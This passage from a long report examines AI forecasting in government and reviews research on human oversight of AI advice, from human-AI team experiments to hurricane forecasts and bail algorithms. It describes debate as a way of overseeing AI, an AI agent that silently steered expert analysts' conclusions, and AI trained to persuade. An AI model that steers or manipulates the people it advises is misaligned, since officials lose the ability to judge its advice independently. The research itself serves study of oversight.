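Fluri and colleagues call a prediction a fixed point if it is still accurate after people react to it. The fuel example has two fixed points, 20% and 95%, and accuracy alone is no reason to prefer the harmless one. Consistency checks do not help either, because an AI can give either number without breaking any rule of probability. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet deal with this problem.

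A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If a 60% forecast of invasion leads an ally to send troops, and the invader backs down, the forecaster gets a poor Brier score of 0.36 for that question, even though the warning may have helped prevent a war.

Some forecasts are hard to score because people act on them and change the outcome. Officials can score forecasts of a river's height in the ordinary way, because publishing a forecast does not change how high the river rises. They cannot score forecasts of flood deaths that way, because a high forecast might lead them to evacuate people who would otherwise have died. Risk scores used in court are even harder to check. If a court jails someone because of a high score, nobody can find out whether that person would have reoffended if released.

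The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), treats prediction as a matter of power. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes her argument that nobody can be certain where a person will be tomorrow without forcing them to be there. A state may look like an excellent forecaster only because it has the power to make its predictions come true.

This matters most when the body that makes a prediction can also act on the person it concerns, as a prison service can. It does not apply to all prediction, since meteorologists cannot influence hurricanes. Harford is also uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind AI forecasts. If many ministries relied on the same supplier, it could influence events by changing a forecast, and its accuracy record might improve as a result.

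### Help for a weaker judge

Officials can automate some of this testing. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used a language model to write related questions and confirm that they were logically linked, producing 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. The model that writes the questions does not need to forecast well. Software can also search for weak points. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for chess positions on which Leela would give contradictory evaluations, it found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

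Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed another method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

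Those debaters could quote passages from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A debate about an invasion would give judges less that they could verify. The minister's staff could check whether the army had called up its reserves, but they would still have to decide whether that should raise the forecast from 12% to 16% or to 40%.

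## Experiments on people reviewing AI advice

A minister who learns that an army has called up its reserves might raise an AI's forecast of invasion from 12% to 40%. The change could improve the forecast or make it worse, and no one can tell which from a single case. But researchers can give the same AI advice to many people, let them change it, and count how often the changes help. They have run hundreds of such experiments. People with an AI usually do better than people without one, but when the AI is better at the task than they are, they usually do worse than the AI alone.

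### When an override helps

An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Suppose that an AI is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share d of its errors but also wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs. If every error costs the same, accuracy after review is

a + d(1 − a) − f·a,

so review helps only if

d(1 − a) > f·a.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions about whether to issue a flood warning and gets 90% of them right. A reviewer overturns 40% of its wrong decisions and 8% of its right ones. The reviewer corrects 40 of the AI's 100 errors but reverses 72 of its 900 correct decisions, so accuracy falls to 86.8%. This happens even though the reviewer has some skill, being five times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, because the AI makes nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones.

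The same reviewer does more harm to a better AI:

| Per 1,000 cases | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer fixes | 40 | 12 |
| Errors the reviewer creates | 72 | about 78 |
| Accuracy after review | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Change due to review | −3.2 points | −6.6 points |

An agency that bought the better AI would see its accuracy rise from 86.8% to 90.4%, but might never notice that its reviewer was now lowering accuracy by twice as much as before.

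The reviewer neither raises nor lowers accuracy when d/f equals a/(1 − a). That ratio is 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and about 32 for one that is right 97% of the time. This reviewer's ratio is 5, so the review improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 83% of the time. Both d and f would probably change with a better AI. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower d, but people may also override it less often, which would lower f.

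The answer can also change if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that all the AI's errors are missed floods, that a missed flood does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and that the reviewer may change "no flood" to "flood" but not the reverse. With the 90% AI, the reviewer's 40 corrections prevent as much harm as 400 false alarms would cause, and the reviewer adds only 72 false alarms. With the 97% AI, review is still worthwhile because the corrections prevent as much harm as 120 false alarms would cause, and the reviewer adds 78. Experiments that report only accuracy can therefore make a cautious reviewer seem less useful than a town would consider them.

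### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person received an AI's input and then made the final decision. The paper measures differences using Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

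People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points below the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points above the AI alone. To achieve that gain, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred cases, or 63%.

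Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. If so, human review works worst when the AI is better than the analyst at the task, which is the situation governments are now entering. An analyst who was an excellent reviewer when she outperformed the AI may become a poor one once the AI overtakes her, even if her own skill hasn't declined.

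Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed on its own, and they varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

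Relatively few researchers measure how the AI performs alone, which matters for government. An agency that compares its officials' performance before and after they get an AI will probably see an improvement and may credit the human in the loop. To find out whether the officials improve on the AI's original recommendations, the agency has to score those recommendations as well.

People sometimes improve on a strong AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on the kind of work court staff do on default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who have not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with the assistant generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them. The task probably made this easier, since a reviewer can check an AI's finding about a legal requirement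 against the case file. An analyst reviewing a forecast of an invasion has no record that shows whether it will happen.

### Forecasting with an AI's help

Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. Some had an assistant designed to give good forecasting advice, while others had one designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no specific forecasts. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the assistant designed to give good advice improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

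Deliberately bad advice was surprisingly helpful, perhaps because even a poor assistant prompts people to think about a question for longer. However, the experiment compared these participants with people using a weaker model, so it does not show whether the participants added anything to the AI's forecasts.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, made that comparison in a small pilot study in Berkeley, California. Participants worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts for questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming sorted the people who had access to an AI into three groups afterwards, according to how they had used it:

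| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI access scored about 0.136 on average, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which scores 0.25. This is worrying because many agencies would ask a careful official to check their own view against the AI's. Ming's notes suggest that these people used the AI to reinforce their first guess rather than challenge it.

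The nine people who reasoned with the AI are the best evidence here that a person can improve a good forecaster's predictions. They scored higher than other AI users on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's point of view. But there were only nine of them, each team answered only ten questions, and people were sorted afterwards, which makes it hard to tell a good method from good luck. Anyone who copied the market price would also have scored about 0.035. Ming plans a larger replication that controls when people forecast relative to the market.

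A person who combines their own forecast with an AI's can end up with a worse forecast than either by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the official by the river starts with a 30% chance of a flood, then sees a low reading on the river gauge. Such readings are three times as common on nights without a flood as on nights with one, so the odds of a flood fall from 3:7 to 1:7, a 12.5% chance. The AI's forecast is also 12.5%, based on the same reading. If the official treats that forecast as independent evidence, the odds fall again to 1:21, or 4.5%. The town evacuates when the chance is above 10%, so the official keeps everyone at home when they should leave.

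Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models this mistake and shows that a more capable AI can make a person who makes it less accurate. Trusting the AI too little can partly compensate, because the person then gives the repeated evidence less weight. In data from people answering test questions, AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correcting their trust would have added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with a much weaker model.

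### Following too much and too little

Automation bias is the usual explanation for failures of review. Several experiments have found the opposite problem, or both together.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

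1. Members of the public did sums against the clock, and decided how much money to return to someone who had lent it to them.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version did not.
3. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if they chose well.
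4. Some decided alone, some with the fair AI's grades and some with the generic AI's grades.

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. But even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

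The generic AI still influenced whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, whereas those who saw the generic AI's grades favoured men. They followed it too little to benefit from its accuracy but enough to take on some of its bias. Professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences affected their choices in every group.

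An official's biases can also affect which advice they follow. Gaudeul and colleagues cite work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In another experiment, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it happened with human advice too.

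The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They think officials were more alert because the Netherlands had just been through a scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. The result may therefore reflect the recent scandal more than how civil servants behave in ordinary times.

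People also choose the wrong outputs to correct. In an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how others had done in a maths test. The students could choose between almost identical estimates from a statistical model and a person. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points.

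But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did, they changed it less. Spotting a large error requires a fairly good idea of the right answer, which they may not have had. An agency that relies on reviewers to catch the AI's worst errors hopes they will adjust those estimates more often, and by more, than estimates with small errors.

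People can defer to an AI much more when it does the analysis as well as giving the answer. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who estimate the effects of policies and other actions for a living. Each analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, two options were defensible, and a coin toss determined which one the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge.

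Participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. The four coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. More than half nevertheless rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so these experts were not making mistakes in the usual sense, and measuring their accuracy would not have revealed a problem. But a minister who read their reports would have seen the judgments of 50 independent experts, when a coin flip had largely determined their choices. It would also be hard to trace a decision back to the people responsible for it, because the experts' explanations mostly left out what had influenced them.

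### Explanations, warnings and practice

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people who review AI advice. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In their 2026 analysis, people using generative AI outperformed people working alone by more when the AI gave explanations. But the studies differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not be the cause. People could also improve just by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right, without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

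In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals could see how much each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These users were still no less likely to follow the generic AI than others were to follow the fair AI.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from telling people how confident the AI was. This is disappointing, because confidence figures should help reviewers decide which cases to check. Suppose the AI is calibrated and the reviewer from the first example sees only cases in which it is 55% confident. In 1,000 such cases, the AI makes 450 errors. The reviewer corrects 180 of them but also changes 44 of the AI's 550 correct calls to wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 55% to 68.6%. Reviewers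 who see a confidence figure beside every case may not limit themselves to the uncertain ones. An agency could send them only those cases, though it would then miss errors the AI makes confidently.

Practice is another possible remedy. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after using it for several rounds with an explanation of how it worked. Longer training with quick feedback might work better. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Flood officials could get such feedback after every storm, but probation officers would have to wait years.

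Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using hard questions designed so that the AI's answer was wrong. People could always decline to answer, but with AI available they almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the AI less and admit ignorance more often, though still far less than people without AI. This matters for officials reviewing a forecast of invasion, because it is often useful for them to say "I don't know".

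### Deciding before seeing the answer

Researchers often recommend that people form their own view before they see the AI's. An official who has already written down 40% should at least notice that the AI's estimate is 12%.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial that gives reason to doubt that people can reliably review AI advice. In the trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

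These figures fit the override condition. At the start, the physicians would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. By the end, all of the AI's advice was wrong, and they still reached the right answer more than half the time. Reviewers like these can lower the accuracy of a good system but also catch some of the errors of a bad one, so an agency that cannot tell whether its system is good will find it hard to decide whether to keep them.

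Some of the physicians made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. They did no better overall than those who saw its answer first, and when the AI was always wrong they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. The trial was small, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. Even so, writing down an answer first evidently does not guarantee that people will stick to it when they should.

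Another method stops people from changing their answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study the "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

In the earlier flood example, the AI was right in 90 of 100 cases and an official was right in 80, and their mistakes were independent. They agreed in 74 cases and were right in 72 of those. Suppose a second official, also right 80% of the time, decides the other 26. This official will get about 21 right, which brings the total to about 93. The result is better than the AI's alone, even though each official is less accurate than the AI and neither has to judge whether to trust it.

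With the same two officials, the method helps only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the method lowers accuracy to 95%. The method also helps less if the officials tend to make the same mistakes as each other or as the AI.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies the method to geopolitical forecasts, including 21,302 that 500 people made on ForecastBench questions. To do so, it converts probabilities into yes-or-no answers. This is a serious limitation for governments, because forecasts of 12% and 40% would both count as "no" and therefore as agreement, even though an ally could send troops at one probability and not at the other.

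Withholding the AI's answer entirely also has drawbacks. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions and never offered a forecast. Those who would probably have copied a forecast scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. A larger share of the group reasoned well with the model, 30% compared with 21%. But almost everyone disliked it, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10, and officials would probably stop using such a model if they had a choice.

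### Persuasive advice

An official can also ask a language model to defend its forecast, and the model will offer many arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to persuade. In the experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

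Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. They had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

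The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An official given many plausible facts at once has little time to check any of them, so limiting the length of an AI's explanations might be an easy precaution.

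Conversations with AI do not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people discussed a donation with an AI or human adviser before deciding. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but the people it advised did not donate differently from those who received human advice or none. Hackenburg and colleagues set their AI the task of persuading, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. A government's supplier could do the same, or could unintentionally make its model persuasive by training it on users' approval.

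These experiments measured agreement on questions with no accepted right answer, so they do not show that persuasion makes forecasts worse, and it could make them better. If the 97% AI persuaded the reviewer in the first example to drop every override, accuracy would rise from 90.4% to 97%. But the AI would also have persuaded the reviewer in the 30 cases where it was wrong, and the reviewer would no longer protect against a system failure. High agreement between officials and a persuasive AI is therefore poor evidence that the officials have judged its advice sound.

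### From volunteers to officials

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that governments ask of them. The newer experiments mostly support this when the AI is better at the task. But they leave out several factors that could make officials better or worse reviewers than volunteers.

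Most importantly, the experiment excluded private information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same facts about each applicant, which made the comparison fair but removed one of the best reasons to involve a person. An official who has heard about a failing dam could have a high d on exactly the nights when it matters most. In interviews, the professionals similarly said that they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than an AI could. They may have been overconfident, but the experiment could not test their claim because everyone saw the same six characteristics.

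Officials also have more at stake than the volunteers, who stood to lose only a few euros. Officials may lose their careers, which could make them check the AI's advice more carefully or follow it so they can blame the machine. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so the same person might review differently under a different employer. Volunteers recruited online may also be unusual, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that such volunteers gained less from AI than other participants did.

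Many experiments also contain far more AI errors than a good system would produce. Marcoccia and colleagues used only wrong answers, and the physicians were given an AI that ended up always wrong. Someone who reviews a 97% accurate system will often see dozens of correct outputs in a row, and may have stopped looking for errors by the time one appears. Officials would then be worse than these volunteers at catching errors, although they might change fewer correct outputs to wrong ones.

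An hour-long experiment also cannot measure the "skill fade" that Ancell warns of, because the volunteers arrived with the skill they already had. If analysts lose their skill over ten years of reviewing, the value of a separate human judgement will decline even if every procedure stays the same.

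## Field studies of predictive systems in public agencies

Field studies can show whether officials handle predictions better than the volunteers in experiments did, as long as the outcomes become known. Hurricane forecasters learn the outcome within five days, while child protection workers may wait years. Courts never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### The official hurricane forecast and its rival

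Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each active storm's position and strongest winds at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff compare each forecast with what the storm did. The centre first used AI models in its daily operations in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) scored Google DeepMind's model and the official forecast on the same storms at the same times in *Forecast Verification Report*. The table shows the average position error in nautical miles.

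| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts from one to three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues call this advantage slight. In the eastern Pacific, its errors were 27% smaller at four days, in a season when the official forecasts there set accuracy records. The official forecasts did better at five days in the Atlantic, but that comparison covers only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, so the difference may be due to chance.

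For storm tracks in 2025, these figures contradict Hogsett's claim in the National Weather Service Q&A that the official forecast beat any single model. The claim was fair for the older physics-based models, the best of which had about 5% less skill than the official forecast in the Atlantic over the three seasons to 2025.

Skill here has an exact meaning. The centre compares each forecast with a simple formula that knows only the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved:

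skill = 100 × (formula's error − forecast's error) / formula's error.

At 48 hours in the Atlantic, the formula's average error was 191 nautical miles. The official forecast's error was 74% smaller and that of DeepMind's model 78% smaller, and these percentages are their skill scores. Comparing forecasts with the formula guards against mistaking a season of storms that were easy to predict for good forecasting.

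The forecasters' errors on wind strength were about the same as the model's. Over the same three seasons, they were better than the models at spotting storms that were about to strengthen rapidly, though most of those models were of the older kind.

In 2026 the gap in track forecasts seems to have widened. By 6 September the errors of DeepMind's model were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, according to Local 10. A month later Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model had predicted a Panhandle landfall from the start, while physics-based models had at first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to Lowry (2026) in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not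 All AI Models are Created Equal*. The traditional ensembles, which run a model many times from slightly different starting points, predicted landfall a day or more too late.

Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the 2026 figures depend heavily on the Pacific. They are also preliminary. The centre published its full comparison for 2025 at the end of March 2026.

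### Issuing a forecast that nobody can explain

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters are a little uncomfortable with the model's opacity because they like to know why an answer is right. They use the model anyway, and people still write and sign the official forecast.

They managed this partly by testing the models before relying on them. The National Weather Service describes two years of checking how the new tools behave in different situations. Forecasters then treated AI as one source among several. Physics-based and AI models work differently and tend to make different mistakes, so a disagreement between them is useful even to someone who cannot tell how the AI produced its forecast. Michael Brennan, the centre's director, told Meszaros that the centre blends the best models, and its blended forecast of Isaias's strength was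 better than DeepMind's.

Blending sources can make a forecast less accurate when one source is much better than the rest, because averaging a correct storm track with wrong ones moves the forecast away from the truth. In 2026 the forecasters could consult DeepMind's model but still predicted tracks less accurately than it did, so on average they would have done better to copy its tracks.

Forecasters accepted some of that loss of accuracy deliberately, because a model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next and they prefer to adjust gradually until they are sure that a change is real. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts shifted sharply between runs, while the official track moved steadily east. Local 10 reported that Franklin, the centre's former branch chief, judged that the official forecast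 had settled on the right track sooner.

Steady forecasts are valuable to anyone who has to order an evacuation. The cost-loss rule treats each decision separately, so it leaves out the added burden on a county that evacuates on Monday, calls people back on Tuesday and evacuates again on Wednesday. A table of average errors also leaves out this burden, which makes the forecasters' caution look like a mistake.

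It is a weaker argument for keeping people in the job permanently, because software could smooth a model's forecasts by averaging its last few runs. AI models are also not always erratic. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that national weather services found the European centre's AI forecasts less jumpy than its physics-based ones.

### Two models at the European centre

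The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies global forecasts to national weather services. It began issuing AI forecasts operationally in February 2025 and kept its physics-based model running alongside them. Haiden and Chevallier report that the AI's errors several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% smaller than the physics-based model's. For rain and snow, the improvement amounts to between half a day and a day of extra warning. These figures compare two computer models, so they don't show that AI outperforms the human forecasters who use those models.

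The AI predicts the position of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based model but underestimates their strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) found that the AI had essentially no skill at predicting hurricane strength in 2025. A civil defence office that knew only its excellent record on tracks could have badly underestimated a dangerous storm. The AI also uses a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail.

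By August 2026, ECMWF's developers had added a correction that cut errors in storm strength to a third of their previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that professionals prefer. The developers could find the fault and test a repair so soon because they had measurements from every storm.

### Why weather is the easiest case

The Hurricane Center issued 538 forecasts for the two oceans in 2025, each covering up to eight future times. Each storm's actual path is known within days, and officials' decisions, such as evacuating a coast, do not change it. Forecasters can therefore score the official forecast and every rival on the same cases, including those in which they ignored the rival.

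The centre also uses its past errors to show how far to trust its next forecast. Its maps show a cone built from circles, each sized to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. For 2026, the Atlantic circle at three days has a radius of 95 nautical miles, a figure a mayor can use without understanding any model.

Congress can also hold the agency to a numerical target for forecast error. Under a federal performance law, the centre's 2025 target for average error in its 48-hour Atlantic forecasts was 52 nautical miles, and it narrowly missed with 53.4. Few other public bodies could report their previous year's prediction error so precisely.

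### What a detained defendant would have done

A judge deciding on bail in the United States has to predict whether a defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble. Court records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released, so they can't establish how well the judge chose whom to detain. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30, and 14 of the 70 fail to return. The records would be the same whether all 30 detained defendants would have fled or only 6, which is the same 20% rate as among those released. The judge would have chosen very well in the first case and no better than chance in the second.

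Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. It also makes an algorithm hard to evaluate. If the algorithm would have released 15 of the 30, nobody knows how those 15 would have behaved.

It may be wrong to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and record, because the judge may have detained them for something the file leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that the two groups then differ in exactly the respect that matters for this comparison.

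Another difficulty is that judges may have aims other than prediction. A judge who jails a low-risk offender as punishment has not misjudged the risk. Studies of bail have less of this problem than studies of sentencing, because in some places the law requires judges to decide bail almost entirely on the risk of flight or rearrest. Even then, researchers count arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

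### The 2018 bail study and its successors

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known attempt to solve the problem in 2018, using arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They relied on the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, although some judges were much more lenient than others. In simplified form, the method works like this:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100.
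2. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release they know.
3. An algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of them to detain, which leaves 80.
4. The researchers compare how many of these 80 failed to return with how many of the strict judge's 80 did.

Both groups of 80 come from similar caseloads, so a difference between them reflects who chose better. The method cannot be used for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions for those defendants.

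"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using an algorithm for bail decisions could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more crime. The algorithm could also have reduced racial disparities.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judges' errors. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it outperformed them. The model reproduced the judges' general habits without their day-to-day variation, so much of that variation must have been noise.

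In 2024 Ashesh Rambachan narrowed the claim by reanalysing the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk, and that an algorithm would have improved on their decisions where they made those mistakes. Whether the algorithm should have made every decision depended on how one weighed detention against crime.

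The 2018 algorithm was also better than most of the tools that courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one justice agency using advanced machine learning for these predictions, a parole board in Pennsylvania. Most tools are simple scoring formulas. Studies of American bail tools suggest that a tool comparing a defendant who went on to offend with one who did not gives the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

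### Which judges' overrides helped

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a US city who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

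The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers looked for what set these six apart by collecting details that the algorithm lacked, such as whether a defendant was homeless, lived out of state or had committed the offence in aggravating circumstances. Adding these details to a model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions, so those judges were probably using some of this information.

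The worse judges also had private information, but they used it badly. They were much more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would misbehave. The better judges were stricter when the alleged offence was violent or aggravated. Six judges are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast suggests that private information makes an override worthwhile only if the judge knows which details are predictive.

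More public pressure did not improve judges' use of algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges facing a competitive election. Just before the vote, they were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their earlier behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

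Those judges may have been protecting themselves. If a release goes wrong, a judge can share the blame if the algorithm recommended it, but not if the judge overrode the algorithm. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a similar pattern. In borderline cases, judges who received a recommendation to be lenient made 30% to 40% more lenient decisions than judges who received no recommendation. This is consistent with the advice making leniency less risky for the judge. If so, an agency can influence its officials' decisions by changing the wording of the advice without changing the prediction.

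### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

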